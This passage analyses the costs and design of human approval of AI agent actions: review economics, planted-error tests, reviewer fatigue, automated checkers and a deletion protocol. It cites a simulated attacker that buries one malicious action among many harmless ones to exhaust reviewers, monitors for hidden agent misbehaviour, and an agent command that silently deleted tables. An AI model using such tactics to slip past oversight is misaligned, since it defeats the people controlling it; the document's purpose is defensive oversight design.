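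Random pairing makes it harder for overseers to coordinate their answers, but two who consult the same AI assistant can still give matching answers without knowing who their partner is.

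## What the checks cost and which approvals should carry them

Having two people check an action separately doubles the total review time, and many overseers don't have time for even one check per action. According to Anthropic, developers using permission prompts face "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day. An overseer who receives 200 requests and needs five minutes to review each would need almost 17 hours to review them all. With two hours available, the overseer could review 24.

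Attestations use some of the same two hours. If each review ends with a one-minute prediction question, the overseer can finish only 20 reviews instead of 24, and if one of those is a planted error, only 19 concern real actions. The checks are still worthwhile if the overseer would have genuinely reviewed fewer than 19 of the 24 actions without them.

### Waiting, building tests and wrongful refusals

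Actions also have to wait for the overseer. If 24 requests arrive together, the average one waits about an hour. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several AI agents that need answers from the same person. They account separately for interrupting the person, the time spent answering, and each period a task stays unfinished. They study requests for missing information, but requests for approval form the same kind of queue.

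They prove that the best order depends on everything in the queue, so a principal can't always find it by scoring each request separately. In the simplest case, when all answers take equally long and the agents have nothing else to do, the best order starts with the task that is most expensive to delay. Suppose two requests each need a five-minute review, and waiting costs $2 a minute for one and 50 cents a minute for the other. Starting with the first costs $15 in delay, and starting with the second costs $22.50.

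Someone also has to build the tests. If a planted error takes $20 of an engineer's time to make and $5 to review, and the principal plants one for every 20 real actions, the tests add $1.25 to the cost of each real action. If overseers wrongly refuse 2% of good actions and each refusal costs colleagues $30 to sort out, refusals add another 60 cents. If the overseer's time is worth a dollar a minute, a five-minute review with a one-minute question therefore costs nearly $8 before counting any delay.

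### Goodwill lost to control

Checks can also make people less willing to do the work. Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested this in a two-player game. One player, the employee, had 120 points and chose how many to give up. The other, the employer, received two points for each point given up. Before the employee chose, the employer could either require a minimum or leave the choice open.

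| Minimum available to the employer | Average given up when imposed | Average given up when not imposed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| 10 points | 17.5 | 23.0 |
| 20 points | 25.4 | 26.7 |

Most employees gave less when the employer imposed a minimum, and most of those who reacted badly said they saw it as a sign of distrust. A low minimum did the most damage because it annoyed people without requiring much of them.

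The engagement condition can produce the same pattern. Suppose reviewing and attesting cost an overseer $9 more than faking, but doing the job properly is worth $4 to them. If genuine reviews pass at a rate of 0.9 and fakes at 0.5, the smallest sufficient reward is $12.50. Tracking scrolling might cut the pass rate for fakes to 0.45, but if the overseer resents the tracking and loses half their goodwill, the required reward rises to $15.56. Planted errors that cut the pass rate for fakes to 0.1 would lower the required reward to $8.75, even with the same loss of goodwill.

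The players in the experiment were not colleagues, and each employer decided whether to control one particular employee. A rule that covers everyone who approves a certain kind of action probably offends people less. Airport screeners, for example, know that planted threats are part of the job.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let D be the loss if a bad action runs. Without a review, the expected loss is pD, where p is the chance that the action is bad. A review that catches a share q of bad actions reduces the expected loss to p(1 − q)D but costs c. It is therefore worthwhile when

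pqD > c.

The table applies this rule to three actions, with invented figures and a q of 0.8. The cost c includes the attestation.

| Action | p | D | Loss a review prevents (pqD) | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible file edit | 2% | $10 | $0.16 | $8 |
| Payment to a supplier | 0.5% | $20,000 | $80 | $15 |
| Permanent deletion from a production database | 1% | $500,000 | $4,000 | $30 |

Nobody should review the file edit individually, even though it is the action most likely to be wrong. Payments above $3,750 are worth reviewing if none of the money from a wrong payment can be recovered.

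An automated check that runs before the overseer sees the action reduces p. If the check catches 89% of bad actions, as Anthropic's did with dangerous commands, reviewing the $20,000 payment prevents a loss of only $8.80, which no longer covers the cost of the review. Reviewing the deletion still prevents a loss of $440.

But that figure assumes that the overseer catches 80% of the errors the automated check missed, which are likely to be harder to catch than average. Anthropic's testers caught only 5% of them. At that rate, even the deletion review prevents just $28 in losses, less than the $30 it costs. A principal who adds a human reviewer after an automated check therefore needs evidence that the reviewer catches errors the check misses.

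The rule tells the principal which reviews to want. The engagement condition tells them whether the overseer will do those reviews.

### Choosing which 24 to review

If more actions pass this test than the overseer has time for, the principal can rank them by the loss that each minute of review prevents. The riskiest action won't always come first. Suppose two actions could each cause a $5,000 loss and take equally long to review. One has a 10% chance of being bad, but overseers would catch the problem only one time in ten, so reviewing it prevents an average loss of $50. The other has a 2% chance, but overseers would catch the problem nine times in ten, so reviewing it prevents an average of $90.

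Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose a similar formula in *Risk Is Not Review Value* for choosing which AI-written answers to check. They multiply the risk of error by how fixable the error is and how much it matters, then divide by the cost of the review. They tested the formula on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review 144. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by the full formula both filled almost all 144 places with wrong answers, but reviewers could have corrected about 102 of the wrong answers chosen by the formula, compared with 43 of those chosen by risk alone. No people took part, and the researchers' own rules determined which errors were fixable. An overseer at an approval gate can stop any bad action by rejecting it, so what matters is whether they would recognize it as bad.

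A review can also be wasted if nothing the overseer might say would change the decision. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) tested a method that chooses cases by how much a reader's response is expected to improve the decision. When the response could realistically change the best action, the method clearly beat one that ignored the reader, but it had no consistent advantage otherwise.

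*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) cites an experiment on hidden misbehavior by AI agents. Sending people only the cases that automated monitors flagged raised the detection rate by about 15% compared with blanket oversight, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, false alarms would add only two needless reviews to a day of 200 requests, but Jarmak points out that a million harmless actions would produce 10,000. A principal with many agents therefore has to convert the percentage into a number of reviews before relying on it.

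### A reviewer who tires

Reviewing fewer actions may do more than save time. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models an automated guard that gives each action a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a person. The guard lets everything else run. In the model, the person catches every dangerous action until they reach their capacity, C reviews. After that, each further review lowers their chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. At the nth review, the chance is

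max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)).

If C is 25, the person catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, 60% of them at the 45th review, and only 20% from the 65th onward. The safest threshold is somewhere in the middle, because a low one sends the person so many routine actions that they are tired when a dangerous one arrives, and a high one lets more dangerous actions run without review.

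| Capacity (C) | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through | Dangerous actions that get through if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These results come from a simulation. Rules and an AI model actually scored the risk of 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, but a formula represented the tiring reviewer. Turan labeled the actions and deliberately included many hard cases. To measure how much reviewers disagree, Turan used three AI personas instead of people, and they agreed only moderately about which actions were risky. Turan discloses all this and calls the main result a direct consequence of assuming that reviewers tire.

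The result also depends on the guard sorting actions reasonably well. If it chose actions for review at random, each additional review would still catch at least 20% of the dangerous actions that would otherwise have run unchecked, and sending everything to the person would be safest. The model therefore doesn't justify fewer reviews for a principal with a poor guard.

Anthropic's planted-command test supports the assumption that detection falls during a session, but not the assumption that people start out perfect, since its testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early on. Turan accepts that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, so the shares getting through would be higher in practice. Turan suggests measuring how people's detection declines with fatigue.

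Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions for review and C was 25, 50 harmless actions were enough for the malicious one to get through 40% of the time. When the guard sent only 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless actions.

### Sending people fewer requests

The principal can reduce the load by sorting actions in advance. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, recommends three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run on their own, medium-risk actions run but trigger a notification, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. If nobody responds in time, the request should go to a second reviewer or the system should fall back on a safe default, such as leaving the data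 alone when the request was to delete it.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask users to approve an agent's plan instead of every step. This avoids many prompts, but the overseer can't tell from the plan what a script will do, so risky steps may still need their own approval. Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission prompts should show whether an action can be undone, which would help overseers decide where to focus.

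Automated checks most reduce the number of requests that reach a human. OpenAI reports that sessions of its coding agent, Codex, stop for human approval about 200 times less often when a second AI agent reviews requests to act outside the restricted environment. With the same reduction, the overseer with 200 requests a day would receive about one.

A limit on requests may also work better than asking agents to use their judgment. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), AI agents limited to one question used 73% less of the user's attention and earned 86% of the reward they earned without a limit. With three questions, they used 36% less attention and earned 94% of the reward. Agents that were only told to ask sparingly used 16% less attention. At an approval gate, an agent that has reached its limit must leave any remaining actions that need approval undone, or it could use the limit to act without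 approval.

### The mechanisms compared

The table shows how each mechanism affects the engagement condition, (s_R − s_N)B ≥ r + a_R − a_N, and where that mechanism seems most useful.

| Mechanism | What it changes | Cost to an honest overseer | Cheapest way to fake it | Suitable approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time stamps and activity traces | Lower s_N until overseers adapt | Loss of privacy | Wait and scroll | Any, to decide what to investigate |
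| Forced delay | Raises a_N if waiting is a burden | Waiting after the review is done | Do other work meanwhile | Rare actions that people approve by habit |
| Signed receipt | Makes failures easier to trace | A few seconds | Sign without reading | Payments and irreversible actions |
| Planted errors | Lower s_N | Time spent on extra actions | Recognize them or copy an AI checker | Frequent actions of one kind |
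| Prediction questions | Lower s_N, raise a_R slightly | About a minute | Ask an AI assistant | Scripts that can run on a copy |
| Written objection or condition | Lowers s_N if someone checks it | A few minutes | Have an AI assistant write it | Unusual actions with several possible faults |
| Live follow-up questions | Lower s_N | About five minutes | Prepare with an AI summary | Few, expensive actions |
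| Personal stake | Raises B | Penalties for honest mistakes | Sign and hope nothing goes wrong | Large losses that are easy to trace |
| Declared level of review | Makes honesty pay better than faking | None if "not reviewed" is free | Claim a review and hope to avoid a test | Queues too long to review in full |
| Second reviewer with hidden answers | Lowers s_N and exposes missed errors | Little, but the principal pays for another review | Consult the same AI assistant | Irreversible actions |

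Using an AI assistant is a shortcut in several rows, so requiring a written objection as well as an answer to a prediction question may give less protection than it seems to, because an overseer can ask the assistant for both. A principal who combines mechanisms should choose ones that are vulnerable to different shortcuts.

### A protocol for deleting customer records

Suppose the online shop stops selling in one country and asks an AI agent to delete its customer records there. If the agent's script also deletes records of customers in other countries, the shop loses $500,000. The shop should first try to make the deletion reversible. If a tested backup would reduce the loss to $20,000 of disruption, the expected loss after an automated check would fall from $550 to $22, and a careful human review would cost more than it could save.

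Suppose instead that the shop has to erase the backups too, so nobody can undo a mistake. The principal could then use the following protocol:

1. The system runs the script on a copy of the database and lists the records that disappear. An automated checker compares the list with the original request and stops the deletion if they don't match.
2. The system picks two qualified overseers at random and reserves time for each. They see the script and the copy, but not the agent's explanation, the checker's verdict or each other's answers.
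3. Each overseer reviews the script, closes it, and answers a randomly drawn question about which customers it will delete.
4. Each writes down a condition under which they would refuse the deletion, and how they checked it. An overseer who couldn't finish can declare "not reviewed" without penalty, and the request goes to someone else.
5. A colleague acting for the principal calls each overseer for five minutes to ask about the script and the condition.
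6. Both overseers sign a receipt that covers the exact script and states that they reviewed it. The database refuses to run the deletion without both signatures. The principal punishes false statements about reviewing, but not honest mistakes.
7. If either overseer refuses, a third person decides. If nobody is available, the deletion waits.

For every ten real deletions, the overseers also receive one planted error that runs only on a copy and is designed to get past the automated checker.

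| Item | Cost per deletion |
|---|---|
| Database copy and automated check | $5.00 |
| Two 20-minute reviews | $40.00 |
| Questions and written conditions, three minutes each | $6.00 |
| Two five-minute calls, counting both people's time | $20.00 |
| Planted errors ($126 each to build and review) | $12.60 |
| Two hours of delay at $10 an hour | $20.00 |
| Wrongful refusals (5% of deletions, $60 each) | $3.00 |
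| **Total** | **$106.60** |

If each overseer catches 80% of the remaining errors and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, together they catch 88%. This prevents an expected loss of $484, more than four times the cost of the protocol. Adding the second overseer raises the detection rate from 80% to 88%, which is worth $44, only slightly more than the roughly $36 cost of that person's review, call and share of the planted errors. If the two overseers missed errors independently, the second would be worth $88. The planted errors help the principal find out which assumption is closer to the truth, though with so few of them it could take years.

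The calls are expensive, but they reduce the reward needed to make reviewing worthwhile for the overseer. Suppose an AI assistant writes the answers for free and they pass 90% of the time, compared with 95% for a genuine reviewer's. Without calls, an accepted attestation would have to be worth $460 to the overseer. With calls, at the earlier pass rates of 95% and 20%, it would have to be worth about $32, which the overseer's job and reputation may provide. Even if the principal paid both overseers $32 in cash on top of their wages, the total would be about $171, well below $484.

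The shop could not use this protocol for all 200 daily requests, because that would cost more than $21,000 a day. The protocol is also suitable only for actions that can wait. For emergencies, Jarmak recommends a bypass that records who is responsible, the reason, the scope, the evidence available at the time and the required follow-up.

### Catching errors or keeping a person responsible

All of these calculations treat human review as a way to prevent losses. If that is its only purpose, automated checks may replace most approvals, and it doesn't matter whether overseers use AI. An overseer who forwards every command to a good checker and follows its verdict protects the company just as well as the checker alone would, but costs more.

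Automated checks are also improving. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the project. A separate AI model then compares the effects with the user's request, and the system keeps or undoes the changes. In one test, the command "make migrate" updated a database but also deleted three tables. Claude Code's auto mode approved the command because the user had requested it, while Caper blocked it after detecting that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes.

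The researchers tested Caper and auto mode on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool did hidden damage. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with Caper and 62.7% with auto mode. Caper blocked only 1% of harmless tasks that looked identical from the outside. Each decision took about three seconds, and the AI model cost about two cents per task.

Some evidence also comes from ordinary use. Among Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But an AI model graded the harm, and because users chose their own mode, the two groups may have been doing different work.

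To catch errors, people still have to decide what counts as an error, measure what the checker misses and handle actions whose effects a copy can't reproduce. Caper can't undo anything that leaves its isolated environment, such as a message to a customer, and the researchers did not test it against attackers who know how it works. They recommend using it alongside human review when the stakes are high.

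Others value human approval because it makes a person responsible for the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says this requires the system's behavior to respond to people's reasons and to be traceable to someone who understood it and could influence it. Its example of failure is a shop in India that denied someone food rations because of the national biometric identity system, with no identifiable person effectively responsible. A more accurate system would wrongly turn away fewer people, but they would still have nobody to hold responsible.

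On this view, genuine review matters even when it catches no additional errors, and an overseer who forwards everything to a checker has not done the job. The view also gives a reason to be careful with tools that help overseers. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes a dilemma in which restricting the actions an overseer can choose may improve safety but weaken the moral responsibility that was the reason for having an overseer. Using AI to understand an action avoids this problem if the overseer can explain the decision and could have made a different one.

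*AI and Human Oversight* (2025) warns, however, that merely inserting people into a decision may create new gaps in responsibility. An overseer who approves hundreds of actions without reading them puts their name on decisions they don't understand. Responsibility might be more real if it belonged to the person who decides which actions run automatically, since that person can study the error rates and change the rules. But someone harmed by a single decision may reasonably want an answer about their own case, which a person who saw only averages can't give.

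Consent is different again. If an AI agent proposes spending $2,000 of a traveler's savings on a flight, a checker might predict with 99% accuracy that the traveler would agree, but the traveler has not agreed. An employee at the company that runs the agent can't agree for them, even after carefully reviewing the booking. The traveler doesn't have to examine every detail, and could authorize any flight under $500 in advance. But they must understand what they are authorizing, so approving a prompt that hides the price wouldn't be meaningful consent, even if the flight was a good choice.

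A principal should therefore decide what each approval is for before choosing its checks. Most of a coding agent's commands need approval only to prevent damage, so the principal can judge any combination of people and software by how many errors it catches and what it costs. When an insurer refuses to pay for a treatment, the patient may also be owed a doctor who considered their case. If so, the insurer has to budget for the doctor's time even if the software makes fewer mistakes.
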